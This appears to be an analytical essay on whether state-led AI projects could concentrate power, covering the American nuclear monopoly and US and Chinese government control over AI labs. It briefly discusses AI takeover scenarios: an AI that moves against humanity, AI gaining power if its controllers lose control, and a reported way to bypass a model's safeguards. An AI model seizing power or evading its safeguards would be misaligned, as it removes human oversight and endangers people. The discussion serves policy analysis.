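# State-led AI projects and the concentration of power: pathways and obstacles

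## What it would mean for a state-led AI project to dominate

A project to develop artificial intelligence, or a wider group of technologies that includes it, is state-led if one or more governments set its main goals, resources or use, whoever owns it. Philosophers, AI researchers and scholars of international relations disagree about how much power such a project could bring. Some expect the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate every other country, and some fear that the few people in charge of the project could then dominate their own country. Others think rivals would catch up, that better technology would not be enough to subdue a nuclear power, or that institutions at home would stop a power grab.

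In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who oppose racing, cite the recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as a sign of how far the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. Supporters often want a settlement as well as a victory. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, think a US national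 project is too dangerous to attempt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* they rate the risk of misuse by rogue actors under such a project as low, but the risks of war, permanent bad government and losing control of the AI as high.

### The basic terms

Narrow AI is strong in a limited domain, such as code-breaking or the choice of military targets. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived, while superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility.

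Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They fit in a file, so a thief who copies the file has the model but still needs compute to run it.

### Decisive advantage, major advantage and singleton

Most of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group summary of the chapter). Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. A weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today (*Decisive strategic advantage*, Effective Altruism Forum). Dominating the world may also be much harder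 than destroying it.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic. Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and solve other problems that separate states cannot solve between them. When an ordinary state goes wrong, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and their success can inspire reform. He worried that none of this could happen under a bad singleton, because nothing would exist outside it.

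In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) considers world domination too high a bar for thinking about catastrophe, because an AI that moved against humanity too early might kill hundreds of millions of people and still fail to take over. He therefore proposes the term "major strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He meant it for AI systems, but it fits states equally well.

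A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. Suppose a government's AI gives it a weapon that could kill a large part of humanity, but its rivals still have nuclear submarines that could destroy it in reply. The government has a major strategic advantage, but not enough to control the world. The advantage becomes decisive if the AI learns to find every submarine and disable every launcher before anyone can fire. If the government doesn't use this advantage and its rivals build new defences, the advantage ends without a singleton forming. If the government instead seizes control of the world's chip factories and prevents anyone from rebuilding a rival force, a singleton exists. States could also create one by treaty, without any of them having had a decisive advantage.

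### Two forms of project, and two meanings of concentrated power

One form of state-led project is an AI lab integrated with one or more governments. Private companies build the leading models today, so a government would have to take a large part in directing one of them, or merge several. The other form is a broad technology programme, in which a state develops many specialised AI systems and perhaps also cognitive enhancement, meaning genetic, pharmacological, electronic or organisational ways of raising human mental ability. Alexey Turchin argues that narrow AI could be enough to give a state a strategic advantage. A lab that depends on one general model can lose much of its lead if someone steals that model's weights. A broad programme has no single file to steal, but its systems must together give the state capabilities that rivals cannot match.

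In either form, a project may give one state power over others, or give a few people power over their own state. Either can happen without the other. A country could dominate the world while its parliament, courts and voters still constrained its government, though foreigners would be subject to a power they could not vote out. A ruler could also use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation he would otherwise need, and so take complete control of a middling country that its neighbours could easily deter.

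The number of people who work on a project is weak evidence of which outcome to expect. Grace notes that Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group that builds an AI from the size of the group that controls it. Five officials might control a project with ten thousand engineers, or an elected legislature might control one with fifty.

### The four premises

The claim that a state-led project could end with a few people ruling the world needs four things to be true.

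1. Control: a government directs the project that builds the most capable systems. This is false if companies keep the real decisions, or if many parties run equally good systems for their own ends. Grace makes the second point in her notes: AI could far surpass humanity in total ability and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different people would control the different copies.
2. Technical lead: the project gets far ahead of its nearest rival, in calendar time or in capability, and stays ahead long enough to act. This is false if rivals follow closely, steal the weights, or slow the leader down.
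3. Conversion into power: the lead gives the state a decisive strategic advantage over other states, and the state uses it. This is false if rivals have adequate countermeasures, as the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers would, in the summary of Rendall and colleagues. It is also false if the leading state could dominate but declines to.
4. Few hands: a small group decides how the state uses that power, and nobody can remove the group. This is false if legislatures, courts, armed forces or foreign partners can still refuse and make the refusal stick.

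Other writers divide the question similarly. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" with three steps: automated research yields a lead that nobody can close, the lead yields a decisive advantage, and the winner neutralises its opponents. They add that the winner might not stay stable at home, which is the starting point of the few-hands premise. Barnett and Scher's list of hurdles for a US project includes keeping the lead, converting it into a decisive advantage and avoiding authoritarian power grabs. Both papers draw attention to an assumption behind all four premises, that the people who run the AI can make it do what they want. If they cannot, the AI itself may end up with the power.

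The control premise also affects how strong the next two premises are. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote a dissent that Grace published with her summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everybody else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely. By the same crude arithmetic, a country with a quarter of world output would only need to triple its productivity to match all the others together. One of Grace's readers objected that even this is more than a project needs, since it could succeed by defeating the world's armies without outproducing its economy.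 Christiano's argument is therefore strong against the idea of a start-up taking over the world, but considerably weaker when applied to a superpower.

A conclusion that needs several conditions at once can be no more probable than the least probable of them, a point that the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* makes about models of catastrophe in general. Write C for control, L for the technical lead, D for domination of other states and F for few hands. Then:

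P(C, L, D and F) = P(C) × P(L given C) × P(D given C and L) × P(F given C, L and D)

The following figures are only illustrations, and nobody has measured them. If the chance of state control is 50%, the chance of a large lead given state control is 40%, and the chance of dominating other states given that lead is 30%, then the chance that the state comes to dominate the others by this path is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. If there is a 50% chance that a few people hold the power given that domination, the chance of reaching that outcome is 3%. Someone who puts all four steps at 70% gets 24%, so a person can find each premise likely and still think the conclusion improbable.

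Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A person might give a 10% chance that a small group ever captures a stable democracy, but 50% if the government already owns machines that can do the work of its soldiers and officials. Using 10% instead of 50% for the last step lowers the product from 3% to 0.6%. A single policy can also affect more than one step. Merging all of a country's labs into one government project probably makes a large lead more likely, and it leaves fewer people whose refusal could stop an abuse. The product covers only one path to concentrated power. The total risk also includes cases where a few people capture a state that doesn't dominate any others, or where a company gains the lead without any government.

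### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The Manhattan Project is one case in which a state-led project gave a single country sole possession of a revolutionary weapon. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the US monopoly from the first test to the second. Experts and officials regularly compare this period with the possible arrival of superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

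The case meets the control premise about as fully as any could, since the American government paid for the project and the army ran it. Zaidi and Dafoe, who study these years for lessons about later technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), add that Britain began a serious bomb programme first, then transferred its expertise to the American one as a junior partner. The case also meets the premise of a large technical lead, if just over four years counts as large.

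The United States struggled to convert its nuclear monopoly into power. It destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945, days before Japan announced its surrender, but it could not get much from the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe relate that Secretary of State James Byrnes, who took a hawkish line at first, came to favour a cooperative plan in late 1945 after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. The arsenal was also small. They put it at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. The Strategic Air Command, which had the task of delivering the bombs from 1946, had no clear doctrine for using them. By the time the United States had a substantial arsenal, its monopoly was almost over.

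People still disagree about whether the United States could have won by force. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States probably did have a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet bomb, but asks for correction from anyone who knows the history better. One of Grace's readers suggested that the United States could have achieved world domination by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that destroying a few more cities might simply have sent the Red Army across the rest of Europe. The small American stockpile supports the second view, at least for the early years.

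The United States also tried to make its monopoly last through an international agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and that no state be able to veto the punishment of violators. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that Moscow had reason to distrust the offer because it began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviets would have given up secrets while the Americans still had their bombs and could abandon the process with little to lose. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first, destroying existing ones within three months, and keeping the veto. In December 1946 ten members voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both governments were negotiating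 largely for propaganda.

Meanwhile the American lead was shrinking, and American leaders did not know how fast. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Sir James Chadwick, the chief British adviser on the bomb, said any nation with the raw materials could build one in five years without American help. Most American intelligence and military planners were still unprepared for the Soviet test of August 1949, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

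Espionage contributed to this. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in early 1946, and von Neumann had been confident even during the war that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the design. A Carnegie Council history of the monopoly (2010) treats it as fundamentally a story about intelligence, but that may overstate the role of spying. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, only a year sooner than Chadwick had expected from a country working alone, so by his estimate the monopoly would have been short even without espionage.

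Bostrom reads the episode as a chance at a singleton that the United States did not take. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based closely on his chapter, describes two options Washington had. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union and if necessary struck first, a policy that Bertrand Russell also supported at times. Or it could have used the monopoly to bargain for a world government with itself at the centre, as a version of which the Baruch Plan was proposed. The article gives the bargain a fair chance of success. Zaidi and Dafoe, who examine the diplomacy in far more detail, conclude that there were several reasons for it to fail, each sufficient on its own, and their account is more convincing.

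The article also explains, following Bostrom, why human governments hold back from such chances. People rarely stake everything they have on even odds of doubling it. Leaders have to fear a split among their own supporters. A first strike would have killed an enormous number of people, been very expensive and perhaps lost public support. Bostrom argues that these considerations would restrain a superintelligent AI much less than they restrained Americans in the 1940s. In a state-led project, humans would still give the orders, so the fear of losing everything would remain, but AI could weaken the other two restraints. A state that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would have much less moral reason to hold back, and leaders who relied on machines would depend less on the loyalty of other people.

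By the definitions above, the United States arguably had a major strategic advantage by 1949, may or may not have had a decisive one, and did not form a singleton. Moral and political restraint may have mattered more than any shortage of bombs. According to Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) considers many explanations for why Washington neither threatened nor fought to preserve its position.

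Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear weapons are in many ways a poor guide to AI. Some of the differences make dominating through AI look easier, but several make it look harder. States controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies do most AI development and will probably continue whatever governments do. AI research is more international and more public than bomb design was, AI is already in use across the economy, and newcomers face lower barriers. A country that wanted a bomb also needed reactors and fissile material, while the main product of an AI project is a file, which can be copied.

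Another difference makes domination look easier. The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, so the Soviet Union could cancel most of the American advantage without matching the American arsenal. *Time* made a similar observation at the start of the atomic age, when it called American superiority in numbers meaningless if 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off. If better AI keeps bringing more power, a rival that reaches the leader's current level four years later may gain very little from it.

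The American nuclear monopoly is least informative about the premise that a few people would hold the power. Grace granted that the United States might have dominated the world with the bomb, but she thought any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same. Such a group would have needed the cooperation of factory workers, bomber crews and officers, any of whom could have refused. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove that obstacle, and the atomic bomb provides no precedent for this.

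## How governments gain control over AI companies

Private companies decide when to train the most capable AI models, what those models refuse to do, and who may use them. The control premise holds if a government takes over enough of these decisions to direct a project, which it can do without owning the companies. Soft nationalisation means controlling AI companies through contracts, reviews, security rules, shares or compulsion, without taking full ownership. The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States, while outright seizure remains an option for a crisis.

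The forms of government control over AI companies range from buying their products to running the only project allowed to build such products. A government can use several forms at once and does not have to start with the weakest.

### Purchasing

A government that buys an AI system can decide which terms of use it will accept and which products its contractors may use in its work. The main test of this power in the United States was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of frontier models (the most capable ones available) to put them on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic, because until early 2026 no other company's AI could run in its classified cloud, as Bloomberg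 Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to back down. Otherwise, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to military needs. Amodei did not back down. In a statement quoted in TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*, he described the supply-chain label as "historically reserved for US adversaries".

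On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Hegseth initially barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, while giving his own department six months to adjust. The formal measures in March were narrower. They required the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products from its own systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

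The Pentagon therefore controlled what its contractors used, but it did not get the version of Claude it wanted, and it lost a supplier it valued. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Claude Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which the company had given only to selected organisations. If those reports are right, one part of the department was relying on Anthropic's technology while the rest was removing it.

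On 5 June, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy in a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), promises a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict" and a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. The policy pressures every company that wants federal business, but a company that can do without that business can still refuse the government's terms.

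### Pre-release review

Reviewing a model before release lets officials learn what it can do while they can still ask for changes or a delay. President Biden's 2023 executive order took an early step towards this by requiring developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. Leading labs have also voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing centre, evaluate their models.

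On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a more formal process for reviewing AI models before release. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can then choose whether to submit covered models for review up to 30 days before release. The order states that it gives no authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

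Industry figures helped keep the process this weak. According to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026), Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May with a 90-day review. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that the review would slow American labs in their competition with China.

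A voluntary process can still become hard to avoid. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the review voluntary in form but emphasises how much infrastructure the order builds around it, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models and regular consultation about launches.

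The restriction of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, shows how officials can affect a release without formal power to block it. The government directed a temporary restriction on access to the model because, according to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass its safeguards. They gave the company no specifics. The Cairo Review, relying on public reporting, says that Amazon Web Services had alerted officials to the problem and that Anthropic considered it too limited to justify broad restrictions.

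It is unclear who ordered the restriction or under what law. The Cairo Review infers that several agencies took part, probably including the Commerce Department and parts of the intelligence community, and that officials and companies improvised the decision together. Much of the evidence is classified or disputed, so the episode shows the government's influence more clearly than its legal authority. It also shows that cloud companies can play a role in government control, since a lab that rents its computers from Amazon has to worry about what Amazon tells the government.

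### Security rules

Security rules let a government decide who may work on a model, where its weights are kept, and which customers may access it. These rules can affect the research itself, even though they look like protective measures. For example, an agency can remove a lab's chief scientist from a project by refusing them a security clearance.

The June memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A presidential memorandum binds agencies, not companies, so it affects labs mostly through their work with the government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, thinks far stricter security is necessary. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he expects extreme vetting,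 constant monitoring, work inside facilities for classified information, and less freedom for researchers to leave. He doubts that any private company could keep its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and he thinks security alone is almost enough reason for a government project.

### Shares

A government's control over a company it holds shares in depends on the size of its stake and the votes attached. A small stake without votes brings in money but no control, while a large stake with votes lets the government elect directors, who choose the chief executive and approve the budget.

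The American discussion has covered both ends of this range. On the day he signed the memorandum, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" AI companies giving the public an ownership stake. Buntz cites a report that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about the government buying shares. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions a much smaller stake of 5%, which OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government. These were only talks and proposals, but the administration already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

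Kalash thinks AI companies may welcome a small public stake as political insurance. A government that profits when a company grows has less reason to investigate it, break it up or make it pay for the harm it causes. He therefore wants an independent fund to hold any shares, with their voting rights capped or suspended. If he is right, public shareholding may not strengthen the case that governments will gain control over AI companies, since a company can gain as much influence over the state as the state gains over it.

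### Compelled supply

A government with the power to compel supply can make a company work for it against the company's wishes. In the United States, the main instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I of the act lets the president require companies to put government contracts ahead of their other business. The act has been broad enough for other purposes too, and President Biden used it as the basis for his 2023 reporting rules for AI companies.

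Hegseth threatened to go further and make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions. In *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, Grantham-Philips describes the aim as broader military authority to use the company's products. The act lets the government move its orders to the front of the queue, but whether it also lets the government make a company retrain its product is open to dispute. The Pentagon's threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep and the second that the military could not do without it. In the end the Pentagon chose to exclude the company.

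### Backing one developer, and full centralisation

A government can also pick one developer and give it money, chips, electricity and contracts that its competitors do not get. The government then decides which company leads, and it can attach conditions to its help. In a small example, India's government has given domestic AI companies public funding and computing power, and Kalash cites reports that it could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. The United States has not picked one AI lab to support in this way. It has excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work while OpenAI's work for the government has grown, which favours Anthropic's competitors in general.

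Full centralisation goes further by allowing only one project in the country to train the most capable general models. The government decides whether and when to train, who takes part, and what happens to the result. The historical model is the Manhattan Project, and plans to do the same for AI exist mainly on paper. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development. It recommends that such a project keep checking whether it can control systems smarter than people, and that it keep the option of stopping.

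The Genesis Mission is the American programme whose language most resembles that of a state AI project. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and use them to train AI for research. His order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The programme gives the government its own AI capacity but does not give officials control of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train.

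### The legal limits in the United States

An American president cannot seize an AI company by order alone. The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened weapons production. Truman relied on his general powers as president, not on a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such a power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither provided it. Congress had considered and rejected a general seizure power in 1947.

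Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the more influential one. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI lab on his own authority would be in much the same position as Truman, who lost his case even though the country was at war. A president who used an existing statute would be far safer, and Congress could also pass a new one. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, and interprets this as early contingency planning.

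Much therefore depends on how broadly judges read statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Hegseth used two such statutes against Anthropic, and the courts have split. On 27 August 2026 a federal district court in California set aside the supply-chain risk designation he had made under one of them, a defence procurement law. That law defines a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not meet that definition. The judge also found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

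On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter. The judges had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling covers Pentagon work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

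The reasoning could apply to every major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, warned that governments could now punish "any company that falls out of favor". They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he made the formal finding supposed to justify it.

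Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, the government can shut a company out of defence work because of what the company has trained its model to refuse, though it still cannot make the company build something else.

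A government takeover would also face practical obstacles. The Cairo Review lists shareholder compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust among the questions a takeover would raise, and none can be settled quickly. The labs are also closely tied to cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products, and a government could not easily separate a lab from these.

### How China directs its AI companies

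China's government influences AI companies through what an essay in the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Its leaders can use Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, public purchasing, partnerships with state-owned companies, compute allocation, and informal instructions from officials. They therefore have less need to seize companies. Many people in Washington assume that the Chinese government could take over its AI companies overnight, which is partly true but mostly misleading, according to the essay.

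A 2025 Chinese law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. The "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry, services, government and science, whereas a weapons programme would concentrate it in a few secure places. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for the state to buy and lease compute, evaluate models, and monitor computing capacity nationally. The agency that supervises the central government's companies is pressing them to invest in compute and work with open-source developers. Chinese leaders can therefore influence what private labs build through the infrastructure and customers those labs rely on.

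China also has reason not to go further. Its best labs depend on researchers who could leave, on contact with foreign science and on competition between companies in several cities. A lab that lost its best people after a takeover could fall behind even with more chips from the state. The Cairo Review predicts harder measures only under conditions such as a war over Taiwan, a serious accident, an indispensable lab that resists guidance, or an American breakthrough. Even then, it predicts that the state would tighten licensing, require government access and give labs direct instructions before any formal change of ownership.

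This evidence weighs against the idea that China is already running a centralised AGI project. A centralised project would put the best researchers and chips in one place and stop others from training comparable models, but the essay describes several competing companies with commercial customers. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, in contrast to OpenAI and Anthropic. This lack of evidence deserves less weight, since China would have good reason to hide such work and outsiders have few ways to check. A secret programme could exist alongside the private companies, but it would have to compete with them for the same people and chips.

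China may be further from formally nationalising its AI companies than Americans often suppose, but it may still have more practical control over them than the United States has over its own. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security, while many Americans regard China's labs as effectively nationalised. If leaders on either side act on these beliefs, they could push the other country towards the state-led project they fear.

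### Forecasts of a government project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected leaps in AI to convince scientists and officials, one after another, that superintelligence was close, helped by a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He thought this could happen without literal nationalisation, through a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or through a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government.

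Later that year, the US-China Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" that also relied mostly on private companies. It wanted Congress to provide multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. In the terms used here, the commission proposed large-scale purchasing and compelled supply, with no transfer of ownership.

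Those who expect soft nationalisation doubt that the government will need a single project. The companies are among the most valuable in the world, and a takeover could damage the competition that gave the United States its lead. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep secret only the last steps that turn them into weapons. If AI is similar, officials can get what they need through contracts, reviews and security rules. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence is closer to a finished weapon, and that copying the weights is enough to steal nearly all of it.

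Events up to late 2026 fit the soft-nationalisation view better. The leading labs have not merged, the government dropped its largest military supplier of classified AI from Pentagon work instead of absorbing it, and Trump shortened a voluntary review after complaints from industry. Still, Aschenbrenner was right about the direction. Mythos was close to the kind of demonstration he had in mind, and it brought labs and intelligence agencies closer together within months. His deadline has not passed, and he expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was after 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for uranium research and a full-scale bomb effort took more than two years to begin. Slow progress in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against him than it may seem.

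Industry leaders have become more open about the possibility of government control. Futurism reported in March 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he considered this unlikely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would be nationalised.

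The most careful estimate of the probability comes from *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a report by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of AI companies. Participants made individual forecasts, saw each other's reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and then forecast again.

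Participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. They had to assume that such a system is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. In principle, one could test for this speedup by comparing ten weeks of unaided work with one week of work using the system. A project counted as government-led if the government both decides whether and when to start or stop development and gets the final model to deploy as it sees fit.

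This test is much stricter than the definition of a state-led project used so far. Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two examples that fail it. In one, the president receives daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it, but the company keeps the model. In the other, a law makes companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model, but the government has no say in the training. The June 2026 order gives the government less than either example would.

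The average forecast was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants divided the total between five ways in which the government could get the system:

| Route | Who builds the system | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | Two or more labs that the government coordinates in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company, under a contract it accepts | 9% |
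| Government laboratory | One government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation | A private lab starts the work and a government lab completes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | One company that the government forces to build it | 3% |

If a government-led project succeeded, participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, rather than a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy. They thought officials would prefer less coercive methods, partly because officials believe in markets and partly because the government lacks expertise. A company that signed a contract under heavy political pressure would still count as a contractor, so the distinction between contract and compulsion is less clear than it appears in the table.

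Participants' main reasons for a higher forecast were the military threat from China and the government's record of leading ambitious technical projects. Their reasons for a lower one were that AI might advance too fast for the government to organise anything, that faster research might not alarm officials as a visible weapon would, and that large appropriations are hard to pass. The historical data were mixed. Among 35 American innovations, government-led projects produced 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. A simple statistical model that weighted every category equally gave a 59% chance, well above the participants' forecasts.

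These numbers are the judgements of eleven people who were very unsure. Their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The forecast also predates the events of 2026. The voluntary review and the dispute over Claude show that the administration is more willing to intervene than before, but neither gave it the power to start or stop training, so they give only modest reason to raise the estimate.

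If the workshop's figure replaces the illustrative 50% for state control in the earlier calculation and the other figures stay the same, the chance that the state comes to dominate others falls from 6% to about 4%. The workshop's figure may be too low, because a government could set a company's main goals, or decide how others may use its models, without meeting both of the workshop's conditions. However, weaker control would probably also make the next step less likely, because a government that cannot merge labs or redirect their chips has fewer ways to build a large technical lead.

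## Whether one project could build and keep a large technical lead

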